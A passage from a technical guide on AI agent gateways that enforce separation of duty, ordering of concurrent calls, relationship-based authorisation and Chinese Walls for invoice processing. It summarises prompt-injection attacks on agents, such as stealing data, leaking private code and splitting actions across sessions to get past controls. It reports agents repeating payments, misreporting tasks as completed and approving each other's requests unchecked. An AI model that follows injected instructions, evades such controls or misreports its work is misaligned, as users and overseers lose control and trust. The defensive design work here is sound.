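### Prohibited combinations in Bounded Agents

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* develops state kept by the monitor into a formal model. At the start of a session, trusted infrastructure creates a signed record of the agent's authority, called its scope. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) lists the permitted resources, action types and data classifications, together with *X*, the pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. When one agent delegates work to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the limits on the second agent's role:

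*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it is bound by every prohibition that appears in either. Delegating a task therefore can't remove a prohibited pair.

During the session, the gateway keeps a set of the action types it has allowed and an ordered list of them. It blocks a new action if its type forms a prohibited pair with any type in the set. It also blocks an action that would complete a prohibited sequence, even if the agent took other actions in between.

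Muruaga proves that if each prohibited outcome requires a particular pair of action types, and *X* contains such a pair for every outcome, then no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. Producing one would require both actions in its pair to run, one after the other. When the gateway checked the later action, the earlier one would already be in the set, so the gateway would refuse the later one. The proof for longer sequences applies the same argument to the final action.

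The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The set of prohibited pairs is complete.
2. The gateway checks actions one at a time.
3. The prohibited pairs stay the same throughout the session.

It also depends on giving each tool the right action type, as the two mislabelled tools in Agent Security Bench showed. Muruaga has not machine-checked the proof, though it is short enough to follow by hand.

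The InjecAgent results show how much the first assumption matters. In each case, the benchmark supplied the earlier tool use, and Muruaga tested whether the system would block the attacker's next call.

| Attack type | No defence | All prohibited pairs | One pair removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stealing, 544 cases | 100% succeeded | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm, 510 cases | 100% succeeded | 60.4% | 82.0% |

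Data theft generally takes two steps, reading something and sending it out, so prohibiting that pair of actions can stop it. The remaining direct-harm attacks needed only one permitted action, such as a harmful payment, so there was no combination to detect. A separation-of-duty rule has the same limitation. It would allow Alice's agent to pay an invoice that Bob entered and Carol approved, even if the supplier were fake.

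The defence also made agents less useful. Muruaga ran 949 pairings of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. The system applied five other checks besides prohibited combinations, including whether an action suited the declared task, so these figures don't show the effect of prohibited combinations alone.

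### Applying the pairs to invoices

Bounded Agents could take the four conflicts in the company's matrix as its prohibited pairs. It would then give the same answers as session scope for the nine calls Alice's agent made on Monday and Tuesday. It would refuse Monday's payment for INV-5 because it compares only action types, not invoices, and would allow Tuesday's payment for INV-7 because each session starts with an empty set.

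Muruaga acknowledges the second problem. The system blocked 23 of 24 attack variants designed to defeat it and allowed the one that split the actions across two sessions. The threat model assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. That may be reasonable for an injected instruction that disappears with the model's context, but invoices often wait days or weeks for payment, so Alice can split the work across sessions without doing anything unusual.

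Separation of duty can also fail because the person who starts a session can declare its purpose. If that declaration explicitly authorises both action types in a prohibited pair, the system lifts the prohibition for that session. This lets a user approve a legitimate combination, such as reading a document and sending it to a client. But if Alice starts a session to "enter and pay INV-7", her declaration could switch off the rule meant to restrain her. A company using the model for separation of duty should therefore disable these overrides for its conflict rules.

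The proof doesn't depend on using a session. Let *E*(*h*, *o*) be the set of duties that human *h* has performed on object *o*. The gateway refuses a duty if it conflicts with anything already in *E*(*h*, *o*), and otherwise adds it to the set. By the same argument, no person can perform two conflicting duties on one object, provided that the gateway handles calls one at a time and nobody empties the set. *E*(Alice, INV-7) contains "enter", so the gateway refuses the payment of INV-7 on any day, whichever of Alice's agents requests it. *E*(Alice, INV-5) is empty, so the payment of INV-5 can go ahead. The history is much larger, however, because it has a set for every person and invoice instead of one for each session.

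### Properties that outlast a permission

Some systems give an agent a permission for only a few minutes. If a conflict rule applied only to current permissions, an agent could get permission to enter invoices, use it, return it, and then get permission to release payments, without ever holding both at once.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes that a session keep the properties of every permission its agent has held, even after the permission expires. A permission can carry any of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. A session must not acquire all three. Any agents that the agent starts share the session's properties, and the session ends only when the system discards the agent's context.

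Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads public issues, one of which contains an instruction to steal private code. The agent gets temporary access to several private repositories. It then requests permission to open a pull request in a public repository, which could publish the code, and the system denies it. The system denies the same request again after the agent's access to the private repositories ends, because the agent may have kept what it read. They present this as an illustration from a short simulation, not as a test of a working system.

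This is stricter than Bounded Agents because holding a permission counts even if the agent never uses it. It can also block legitimate work. A developer who wants an agent to move private code into a public project would need an exception from the owner or a trusted way to hand over a cleaned copy. Starting a new session would not be enough if the new agent had to read the same private data and untrusted text.

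For invoices, the company could treat "has been able to enter invoices" as a persistent property and refuse payment permission to any session that has it. That would close the gap left by returning a permission, but it would still block payments for invoices that other people entered, and the record of Monday's work would still be lost when the session ended. Parkinson and colleagues discard the record along with the agent's context because the data they want to contain is in that context. Discarding the context doesn't change who entered INV-7, so that record has to stay in the ERP system or the action history.

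## Preventing two simultaneous calls from both being allowed

Suppose Alice's agent, ap-agent-1, has started two sub-agents to process invoices. At the same moment, ap-agent-2 calls enter_invoice for INV-7 and ap-agent-3 calls release_payment for it. The gateway identifies both sub-agents as acting for Alice. For each call, it checks *E*(Alice, INV-7), the set of duties she has already performed on the invoice.

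| Time | Call from ap-agent-2 | Call from ap-agent-3 | *E*(Alice, INV-7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Gateway reads the history | | Empty |
| 2 ms | | Gateway reads the history | Empty |
| 5 ms | Engine allows the entry | | Empty |
| 7 ms | | Engine allows the payment | Empty |
| 40 ms | ERP system enters INV-7, gateway records it | | Enter |
| 60 ms | | ERP system pays INV-7, gateway records it | Enter, release |

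The history now contains a full record of the violation, but the payment has already gone through. If ap-agent-3 had made its call 50 milliseconds later, the engine would have refused the payment.

The safer policies, which require a record of somebody entering the invoice, would refuse this payment because no such record exists at 2 ms. But they can still fail. Suppose Bob entered INV-7 last week and Carol approved it. Now ap-agent-2 re-enters it to correct the amount while ap-agent-3 pays it. All the required records exist and none names Alice, so both calls pass.

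### Why a correct policy does not help

Both answers are correct for the facts the engine received, but those facts changed between the decision and the payment. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this failure stale authorization. In Peng's smallest test, a team had spent 9 of its 10 credits when two one-credit transfers arrived together. Cedar received the team's spending as context and allowed both. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that covered only 50. With Cedar, about 81 went through on average, compared with exactly 50 with a lock, a transaction or a reservation.

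The two transfers came from different accounts, so an ordinary database had no reason to put them in order. Alice's calls are similar, since one changes an invoice and the other adds a payment. They conflict because one call changes a fact that the policy reads when it checks the other. Peng therefore requires the protection to cover more than the data a call changes:

*R*ᴾ ∪ *R*ᴱ ∪ *W*ᴱ ⊆ *L*

Here *R*ᴾ is what the policy reads, *R*ᴱ and *W*ᴱ are what the action reads and writes, and *L* is what the system protects while it decides and acts. For the payment of INV-8, *L* must include supplier V-12 as well as the invoice, because the policy also reads who created the supplier.

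Two simultaneous calls can still both be allowed after the check is moved into the database, because the PostgreSQL row-level rule that compares the payer with `entered_by` does not account for another transaction's uncommitted correction.

Agents can routinely take two actions within a few milliseconds, which a clerk using ERP screens rarely does. A model can write several tool calls in one reply, and some agent software runs them in parallel. Running one agent's calls in order would prevent a race between them, but sub-agents run separately, so their calls can still race. Muruaga's proof about prohibited pairs covers sub-agents only if the gateway checks their calls one at a time.

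### Four ways to put the calls in order

Each remedy turns checking the history and adding to it into a single step. The simplest is to give each invoice its own queue, with one worker that takes calls in turn:

```python
queue_for(call.invoice).put(call)

# the only worker on that queue
for call in queue:
    if engine.decide(call, history.read(call.invoice)) == "allow":
        history.add(call)
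        forward(call)
    else:
        refuse(call)
```

A lock can prevent two simultaneous calls from both being allowed without a dedicated worker. It also works for calls that depend on several objects, as long as every process locks the objects in the same order. Otherwise, two calls could each hold a lock the other needs and wait forever.

```python
with lock("INV-8", "V-12"):
    facts = history.read("INV-8", "V-12")
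    if engine.decide(call, facts) != "allow":
        return refuse(call)
    history.add(call)
forward(call)
```

A single lock for the whole system would be simpler still. In Peng's tests with 32 clients and 16 budgets, it was slightly faster than separate locks when the protected work took almost no time. When that work took 10 milliseconds, the single lock handled 52.7 operations a second, compared with 86.4 for separate locks.

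The gateway should also read the clock after it gets the lock. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, describes a gate that originally read the clock before waiting for the lock, so an approval could expire during the wait and still pass.

The third remedy uses a database constraint. In the company's matrix, entering, approving and paying all conflict on the same invoice, so each person may have only one duty per invoice. With a unique key on the invoice and the human, PostgreSQL can enforce that in one statement:

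```sql
INSERT INTO duties (invoice_id, human, duty)
VALUES ('INV-7', 'alice', 'release')
ON CONFLICT (invoice_id, human) DO UPDATE
  SET duty = EXCLUDED.duty
  WHERE duties.duty = EXCLUDED.duty
RETURNING duty;
```

The statement returns a row if Alice has no duty on INV-7 yet, or already has this one. Otherwise it returns nothing and the gateway refuses the call. If two such statements arrive together, the database makes one wait for the other.

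This constraint would be too strict for a matrix in which only some of the duties conflict, but a conditional write works there too. Each invoice's history gets a version number, and the gateway notes the version it gave the engine, say 12. It then adds the new record only if the version is still 12, and raises the number to 13 in the same transaction. If another call has already changed the version, the gateway rereads the history and queries the engine again. Putting the read and the write in one transaction is not enough at PostgreSQL's default isolation level, because two transactions can both read the old history before either commits. The strictest level, serializable, detects this and makes one of them fail.

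The last remedy is to reserve the duty before the call, then confirm or release it afterwards:

```python
with transaction(), lock("INV-7"):
    facts = history.read("INV-7")        # includes reservations
    if engine.decide(call, facts) != "allow":
        return refuse(call)
    history.add(call, op="op-51", status="reserved")

result = erp.release_payment("INV-7", key="op-51")

if result == "paid":      history.set("op-51", "confirmed")
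elif result == "failed":  history.set("op-51", "released")
# after a timeout, leave it reserved and ask the ERP system
```

Zhou and Zhang argue for reservations using the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. If checking the remaining quantity and reserving it are one indivisible step, the first agent's reservation leaves nothing for the second. Likewise, whichever of Alice's sub-agents first reserves a duty on INV-7 blocks the other, even though neither has changed anything in the ERP system yet.

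### When the process crashes between the decision and the effect

| Remedy | Main cost | If the gateway crashes after recording the duty but before making the call |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Every copy of the gateway must send an invoice's calls to the same worker | The queue may deliver the call again, so the worker has to recognise it |
| Lock | Calls on the same objects wait for each other | The lock can free itself, but the history shows an action that may not have happened |
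| Constraint or conditional write | Part of the rule moves into the database schema, or calls have to retry | The record stays and looks like a completed action |
| Reservation | Extra writes, and someone has to settle the leftovers | The record stays with the status "reserved", so a recovery program can find it |

All four versions record the duty before making the call, so a crash can't leave an action out of the history. A crash can still leave a record of an action that never happened, which may needlessly stop Alice from working on an invoice.

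In one test, Wang killed ZeroGate after it had committed its decision but before it sent the request. The receipt survived, nothing had reached the outside service, and the gate refused a second attempt as a replay. The controller could still finish the job because it had kept the original request and the five-minute approval had not expired. Wang notes that two regions with separate databases could each admit a copy of the same approval, so all copies of a company's gateway need to share one history for each invoice.

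The gap disappears if the history and the invoices are in the same database, because one transaction can then record the duty and make the change. A bank transfer can't be part of that transaction. For outside actions like this, Peng suggests making a reservation first, then consuming, releasing or quarantining it once the outcome is clear, but leaves designing and testing that protocol to future work.

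Letting old reservations expire on a timer alone brings the race back. Suppose Alice's correction of INV-7 is delayed in the network when its reservation expires. The gateway allows her payment, and then the correction arrives.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a safer kind of expiry. One service issues a single-use reservation for a specific change, and the service making the change consumes the reservation in the same step as its write. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, nobody can use the reservation more than τ + 2ε after it is issued. The history store could therefore wait that long, query the ERP system to see whether it consumed the reservation, and free the duty if it did not. This works only if the ERP system checks reservations, and a company may not be able to add that check.

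### Retries and unknown outcomes

A payment request that times out may be lost, completed, or still in transit. The conflict rules don't prevent a second payment of INV-7, because both payments involve the same duty.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services with deliberate faults. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually looked up the result before retrying, and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, and when the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%.

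Li also proves that checking whether the original request took effect before retrying can't always prevent duplicates. If the original never runs, the agent has to send another request to finish the task. But a late request looks the same in every lookup until it takes effect, so the agent will retry then too, and both requests will go through. A known limit on the delay would solve this, since the agent could wait that long before retrying, but few services publish one.

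An idempotency key, like the request number in Zhu and Wang's protocol, identifies one operation across all attempts, so a service that supports keys can avoid repeating it. Offering keys on every write cut the duplicate rate in Li's runs from 28% to 4%. With late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key, or had made up a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The gateway should therefore choose the key itself. It shouldn't retry payments automatically without a key, because automatic retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. It also can't rely on the agent's report of what happened, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

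How well a key works depends on the information it is made from. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time interval. A request therefore gets a new key if it comes from a different sub-agent or its contents change.

Agents often change a request when they retry it. Zhou and Zhang point out that, after a timeout, an agent may plan again, then alter the arguments, split the request or switch tools. If the $48,000 payment for INV-7 times out, Alice's agent might try two payments of $24,000, or upload a payment file through import_file. Each is a new request for the same purpose, so a key based on its contents won't match the original request's key.

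The company can instead base the key on the duty and the invoice, in this case "release payment for INV-7". While that reservation is open, the gateway refuses any other payment of INV-7, regardless of tool, amount or agent. For instalments, the key would also need a number for each planned payment. An agent could still enter the same bill again under a new invoice number, so the ERP system still needs its usual check for duplicate supplier invoice numbers.

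*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) likewise keeps the reservation for a refund when its confirmation is missing. This is more cautious than the transactional outbox, a common technique that saves an outgoing message together with the local change and sends it later, repeatedly if necessary. Matoi resends only if the receiver recognises duplicates.

### Records that disappear

The history can also lose records when several processes write to it at once. Jing measured this on a log file to which up to eight writers added lines:

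| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix was to lock the file, write each record in a single operation and force it to disk before continuing. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Before the fix, the tests also left 12 torn lines in the log, and the program that read it skipped malformed lines without reporting them.

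A lost record can make a later check pass wrongly, even when the conflicting calls are a day apart. If the log loses Alice's Monday correction of INV-7, she can pay the invoice on Tuesday. The record may have been lost because somebody else's work on an unrelated invoice was being logged at the same time, so a lock on INV-7 would not have prevented the error. If the log is a file, every writer must use the same file lock. A database that handles simultaneous writes is usually the better choice.

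### A test that exposes the race

Tests that make one call at a time will miss all of this. Jing's log was complete in the sequential benchmark. The following test, for a copy of the system, sends two conflicting calls together:

```python
for i in range(500):
    inv = test_invoice(entered_by="bob", approved_by="carol")
    run_together(
        call("ap-agent-2", "enter_invoice", inv),   # a correction
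        call("ap-agent-3", "release_payment", inv))
    assert erp.count_actions(inv, human="alice") == 1
```

Testing should start by running the calls one after the other, in both orders. The gateway should refuse the second call each time. If it doesn't, the policy or the mapping is wrong, and the race test would only make the fault harder to find.

The next step is to add a pause of about 200 milliseconds between the engine's answer and the write to the history, and run the two calls at the same time. An unprotected gateway will then allow both almost every time, while a protected one will make one call wait and then refuse it. The test should not wait until both calls have been through the engine, because a correct lock never lets that happen and the test would hang. It should count the actions in the ERP system rather than rely on the gateway's replies. If the company runs more than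 one copy of the gateway, the two calls should go through different copies.

Three variations cover the other failures:

1. Send hundreds of permitted calls for different invoices at once, then compare the number of records in the history with the number of changes in the ERP system.
2. Kill the gateway after it reserves Alice's correction and before it makes the call. After a restart, her payment of that invoice should still fail.
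3. Delay the ERP system's reply to a payment until the agent's call times out, then request the same payment as two halves from another sub-agent. The test bank account should show one payment.

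## Deciding who counts as the same party

Every conflict rule compares the party requesting an action with whoever acted before. Alice directs both her entry agent and her payment agent, so the two are not independent, and the rule has to compare the people directing the agents.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989), which set rules to keep financial analysts away from the secrets of competing clients, likewise defined a user as a human being. If each combination of a person and a program had counted as a separate party, an analyst could have opened two competitors' files by using a different program for each.

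### A test based on the responsible human

Let *R*(*c*) be the set of people responsible for call *c*, usually just one person. Two calls come from different parties only if their sets are both non-empty and share no members. If the gateway can't establish who is responsible for a call, *R*(*c*) is empty, and the engine should refuse any action that needs a different party.

The members of *R*(*c*) must be people, not accounts. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) assumes that each person has exactly one user identity and leaves administrators to ensure this. Alice may have a clerk's account, an administrator's account and an older ERP login. Unless the gateway maps all three to one staff number, she can enter an invoice from one account and pay it from another.

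Agents can still have their own identities, which OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends so that a company can revoke an agent's access without affecting the user it serves. Permissions can then belong to the agent, while the conflict rules compare the humans the agents serve.

Here is the test applied to five cases. In each, Alice has entered INV-7. Dana is Alice's manager.

| Later action | Responsible | Independent of Alice? |
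|---|---|---|
| Alice's second agent pays INV-7 | Alice | No |
| An agent shared by the team pays it at Bob's request | Bob | Yes |
| A scheduled agent that Alice set up pays it overnight | Alice | No |
| Alice's agent asks Bob's agent to approve it, and that agent does so without consulting Bob | Alice and Bob | No |
| Dana's agent approves it on her instructions | Dana | Yes, as far as the gateway can tell |

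With a shared agent, the gateway has to identify the person behind each request, because the agent's identity is the same for everyone. Auth0, an identity company, similarly says that an agent acting for one user should not be able to satisfy a task that another user created. This is harder in a group chat, where a payment may follow from any participant's messages. If Alice and Bob share a session, *R*(*c*) contains both of them, so Bob can't pay INV-7 through it. Giving each person a separate session avoids the problem.

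A scheduled agent often runs under its own identity or a service credential, with no user present. If the company treated it as an independent party, Alice could enter invoices and have a scheduled agent she had set up pay them. The company should therefore count the agent's named owner and anyone who has changed its instructions as its responsible humans. A company that wants an overnight payment run could assign it to someone who neither enters nor approves invoices.

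When one agent asks another for approval, whether they count as the same party depends on who controls the second agent. If Alice's agent started it, Alice is responsible for both. If it belongs to Bob, a request alone does not make Alice responsible for it, since clerks routinely ask colleagues for approvals. But the second agent's model reads whatever Alice's agent has written, and that text may determine its decision. An approval step is meant to have Bob make the decision himself. Until he does, the cautious choice is to count both Alice and Bob as responsible for the approval. There is little evidence on how often agents approve each other's requests without scrutiny. Jing excluded collusion between agents from the experiments.

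Dana's approval passes the test because Dana and Alice are different people. But if Dana told Alice to enter the invoice, Dana controlled both steps, and the gateway has no record of that conversation. The approval also passes if Dana enters the invoice and Alice approves it, although Alice may be reluctant to reject something her manager entered. A company worried about this can forbid approvals within a reporting line if the engine can look up who reports to whom.

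### The deciding facts are often missing from the call

A call to release_payment doesn't show who wrote an agent's schedule or who manages Alice. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied what agents do when such facts are missing. In one example, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool's output reveals the restriction, so the agent shares all three files.

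Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 risky cases like this and 60 safe ones. Some involve a contact who has left or a deal that has ended, and others depend on something the agent read earlier in the session. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every case, and human reviewers labelled all 600 runs. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The system prompt included instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the violation rate.

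Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced violations from 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%) to 122 (40.7%). The models still lacked the facts needed to apply the rules, such as which file was restricted. Violation rates ranged from 25% for the best model to 85% for the worst.

Wu and Gong then tested two external checks on the original runs, which contained 304 violations:

| Check | Violations caught | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
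|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the visible content | 122 (40.1%) | 5 | 68.8% |
| Sentinel, which has the organisation's data | 267 (87.8%) | 5 | 93.0% |

Sentinel keeps a graph of people, documents and projects. Before each outgoing action, it applies the action to a temporary copy of the graph and checks whether the result would break any of seven rules. The graph contained every relevant fact because Wu and Gong built it along with the benchmark, so 93.0% is close to a best case. The content filter was a simple pattern matcher, and a commercial product might do better.

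Another experiment removed people and documents from the graph at random. It appears to use the 60 designed cases, not the models' actual runs. Sentinel caught all the violations with the full graph, but on average it caught 86.8% with 90% of the entries left and 51.6% with half left. Deleting a single well-connected contact lowered the detection rate by 23.3 percentage points.

The benchmark covers email and file sharing, so its percentages don't apply to invoices. Invoice checks probably depend on complete data too, though. For example, if the company's list of agents omits the one that Alice set up last week, the same-party test has no record linking that agent to her.

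### Storing relationships and following them

Relationship-based access control stores facts of this kind as links between people and things, and decides a request by following the links. The best-known example is Google's Zanzibar, which checks permissions for Drive, YouTube and other services. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues reported in *Zanzibar* (2019) that the system held more than two trillion access control lists and answered millions of checks a second.

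Zanzibar stores each link as a tuple, written `object#relation@user`. For example, `invoice:INV-7#entered_by@user:alice` records that Alice entered INV-7. The last part can also be a set, such as all members of a department, and that set can include other sets. To check whether a user has a given relation to an object, the system may have to follow a long chain of links.

OpenFGA, an open-source engine that Auth0's developers created, and SpiceDB, from the company AuthZed, both follow Zanzibar's design. According to OpenFGA's *Configuration Language* and AuthZed's *Schema Language*, they combine sets of users with these operators:

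| Meaning | OpenFGA | SpiceDB |
|---|---|---|
| In either set (union) | `a or b` | `a + b` |
| In both sets (intersection) | `a and b` | `a & b` |
| In the first set but not the second (exclusion) | `a but not b` | `a - b` |
| Has relation `a` to the object linked by `b` | `a from b` | `b->a` |

The following OpenFGA model lets payment officers release a payment, except anyone who entered the invoice directly or through an agent:

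```
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type department
  relations
    define payment_officer: [user]

type session
  relations
    define started_by: [session]
    define responsible: [user] or responsible from started_by

type invoice
  relations
    define department: [department]
    define entered_by: [user]
    define entered_in: [session]
    define enterer: entered_by or responsible from entered_in
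    define release_payment: payment_officer from department but not enterer
```

Square brackets list the types that a stored tuple may link to. `entered_by` is for invoices that people enter on an ERP screen, and `entered_in` is for those that an agent enters. The `responsible` relation refers to itself, so it also covers chains of sub-agents of any length.

The model links invoices to sessions, not agents, because a company can reassign an agent. Suppose Alice entered INV-7 through ap-agent-1, and the company reassigned that agent to Bob on Tuesday. If the model linked the invoice to the agent, the engine would treat Bob as the person who entered it and would let Alice pay it. A session belongs to one person throughout, so the model also works when several people share an agent.

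This time, suppose a sub-agent entered INV-7 on Monday in session s-203-1, which Alice's main session, s-203, had started. The store contains these tuples:

| Object | Relation | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice:INV-7` | `department` | `department:payables` |
| `department:payables` | `payment_officer` | `user:alice` |
| `department:payables` | `payment_officer` | `user:bob` |
| `invoice:INV-7` | `entered_in` | `session:s-203-1` |
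| `session:s-203-1` | `started_by` | `session:s-203` |
| `session:s-203` | `responsible` | `user:alice` |

On Tuesday, another of Alice's agents calls release_payment for INV-7. The gateway finds from the agent's credentials that it acts for Alice, and asks whether `user:alice` has the relation `release_payment` to `invoice:INV-7`. The engine works through the definition:

1. It follows `department` from INV-7 to payables and finds Alice among the payment officers, so she is in the first set.
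2. It looks for people who entered INV-7 directly and finds none.
3. It follows `entered_in` to s-203-1, which has no responsible human of its own.
4. It follows `started_by` to s-203 and finds Alice, so she is also in the excluded set.
5. Because Alice is in both sets, the answer is no.

For Bob, the first step succeeds and the search for an enterer never reaches him, so he may pay.

The gateway has to check the human's permissions. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* shows how to grant permissions to agents in the same way as to users, but its example does not link an agent to a person. If a developer followed that pattern and made ap-agent-1 a payment officer, a check on `agent:ap-agent-1` would succeed because the rule excludes Alice, not the agent. The gateway can check whether the agent may use the tool and whether Alice may pay this invoice, and require both checks to pass. OpenFGA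 recommends a similar pair of checks, on the user and on the agent's task.

Exclusion also has the weakness that Cedar's forbid policies have. If the `entered_in` tuple is missing, the engine finds no enterer and lets Alice pay. An intersection can require proof that somebody recorded the entry:

```
define entry_recorded: [user:*]
define release_payment: (payment_officer from department and entry_recorded) but not enterer
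```

`user:*` stands for every user. When an invoice arrives, the gateway writes a tuple linking `entry_recorded` to `user:*` in the same request as the tuple that identifies who entered it. An invoice with neither tuple therefore can't be paid. The wildcard alone doesn't let anyone pay, because the payer must also be a payment officer.

In SpiceDB, the order of operations needs care. Someone might write the payment rule in one line:

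```
permission release_payment =
  department->payment_officer - entered_by + entered_in->responsible
```

SpiceDB applies `+` before `-`, so this expression excludes both kinds of enterer, as intended. If SpiceDB evaluated it from left to right, it would give the person whose agent entered the invoice permission for the payment. AuthZed plans to add a flag that changes the order, so the two excluded sets should be in brackets.

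An ordinary arrow in SpiceDB succeeds if any one linked object passes, so a permission on a batch of payments written as `invoice->release_payment` would let Alice release INV-7 as long as the batch also contained an invoice she was allowed to pay. Writing it as `invoice.all(release_payment)` requires her to have permission for every invoice in the batch. AuthZed warns that this can be slow because the engine has to load every invoice.

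### When the stored relationships are out of date

Systems like these keep copies of their data in several places, so a check may use an old copy. This is mostly harmless when the copy lacks a new tuple that grants something, because the user just has to wait. When the missing tuple excludes somebody, the check allows an action that the rule forbids.

Suppose Bob entered INV-7 last week. At 10:00:00 Alice's agent corrects it, and the gateway adds a tuple for her session. At 10:00:03 her agent tries to pay the invoice. If the engine uses a copy of the tuples from 09:59:58, it finds only Bob's entry and allows the payment. The `entry_recorded` test doesn't prevent this, because Bob's entry satisfies it.

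Pang and colleagues call a related failure the "new enemy" problem. A manager removes someone from a folder's access list and then asks a colleague to put new documents in the folder. If the system checks access against the old list, the removed person can read the new documents.

Zanzibar addresses this with a consistency token called a zookie, an opaque value that encodes a time. The application gets a token when content changes and stores it with that content. It sends the token with later checks, and Zanzibar must use data at least as recent as the encoded time. SpiceDB has an equivalent called a ZedToken. In the example, the write at 10:00:00 would return a token, and the company would store it with INV-7. The payment check would include that token, so SpiceDB could not use the copy from 09:59:58.

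A token covers only changes made up to its timestamp. If the company removed Alice as a payment officer at 10:00:02, a check using the token from 10:00:00 could still rely on data that lists her as one. AuthZed therefore advises updating the stored token whenever the resource or its permissions change. For actions that modify content, Zanzibar uses no token and evaluates the latest data. A payment is such an action, so its check should also use the latest data.

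The company has to request this explicitly. SpiceDB's checks default to the fastest available data, so the option for a payment is `fully_consistent`. OpenFGA has no consistency tokens yet, according to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*. Its cache is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, only checks marked `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` bypass it. According to Auth0's *Query Consistency Modes*, Auth0's hosted version has two caches that each keep results for 10 seconds, so a deleted tuple may still count up to 20 seconds after the first read.

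Even the latest data can change between the check and the payment. The gateway still needs a lock or reservation on the invoice.

### Chinese Walls

Some conflicts come from what a person has read. Suppose Alice works for an accounting firm that handles the bills of two rival oil companies, Oil A and Oil B. Once she has seen Oil A's prices, she should not work on Oil B's files. Brewer and Nash call this rule a Chinese Wall.

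They group files by company, and competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. At first Alice may open any company's files. If she opens Oil A's, she can still open the bank's, but never Oil B's. Had she started with Oil B, Oil A would be closed to her. Formally, user *u* may open file *r* only if, for every file *c* that *u* has already opened,

*x*(*c*) ≠ *x*(*r*) or *y*(*c*) = *y*(*r*)

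where *x* is a file's conflict class and *y* is its company. Each earlier file must either belong to a different class or come from the same company. OpenFGA can express this as an exclusion:

```
type client
  relations
    define analyst: [user]
    define competitor: [client]
    define has_read: [user]
    define read_files: analyst but not has_read from competitor
```

The gateway writes a `has_read` tuple for the responsible human before it releases the first file. Brewer and Nash prove that a class of five competitors needs at least five analysts. Five agents working for Alice would not meet that requirement, because everything they read is attributed to her.

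Information can also cross the wall through a third company's files. Suppose Alice has read Oil A's and the bank's files, and Bob has read Oil B's and the bank's. If Alice's agent copies Oil A's prices into a bank file, Bob can read them there. Brewer and Nash prevent this by letting a user write to a company's files only if the user has read no other company's confidential files, not counting properly anonymised data.

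Sandhu objects that this rule makes the system almost unusable, because anyone who has read two companies' files can no longer write at all. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) also note that a user can lose write access. For example, an agent halfway through a report for Oil A could look something up in the bank's files and then be unable to save the report.

Sandhu solves this by applying the write rule to running programs instead of people. Alice may work for both Oil A and the bank, but each of her sessions handles only one of them. Sandhu trusts the consultant, who could always pass on secrets by telephone, but not the program, which might contain hidden malicious code. This approach suits agents well because an instruction hidden in one of Oil A's invoices could make an agent copy confidential prices elsewhere without Alice knowing. A session with no access to the bank's files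 could not copy the prices into them.

An agent's sessions can be treated as separate parties only if nothing carries over between them. An agent that saves notes on Oil A and loads them the next day has, in effect, read Oil A's files again. Every saved note needs a label listing all the companies whose data the session had seen when it wrote the note. If the session had read both Oil A's and the bank's files, the label lists both, even if the note seems to be only about the bank. Before loading a note, the gateway runs the same check it would run if the agent were opening the files of every company on the label.

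**Agents that serve several staff.** Suppose a shared agent works for Alice on Oil A in the morning and for Bob on Oil B in the afternoon. If the agent keeps no memory, the gateway only has to check each person's own reading history. If it keeps memory, it must not load the morning's notes for Bob, though both people may use notes labelled only with the bank.

The gateway also has to update a person's history when the agent loads a note. If Carol has read nothing and the shared agent loads a note about Oil A while working for her, she may learn its contents from the agent's answers. The gateway should then record Oil A in her history, which bars her from Oil B. An unrestricted search of the shared memory could bar Carol from a client she was about to work for, so the agent should search only the notes for the client she has chosen.

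Fine-tuning the shared model on Oil A's files would be worse. Information from those files could then appear in any session, so nobody working on Oil B could use the model.

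## Holding a call until a second person approves

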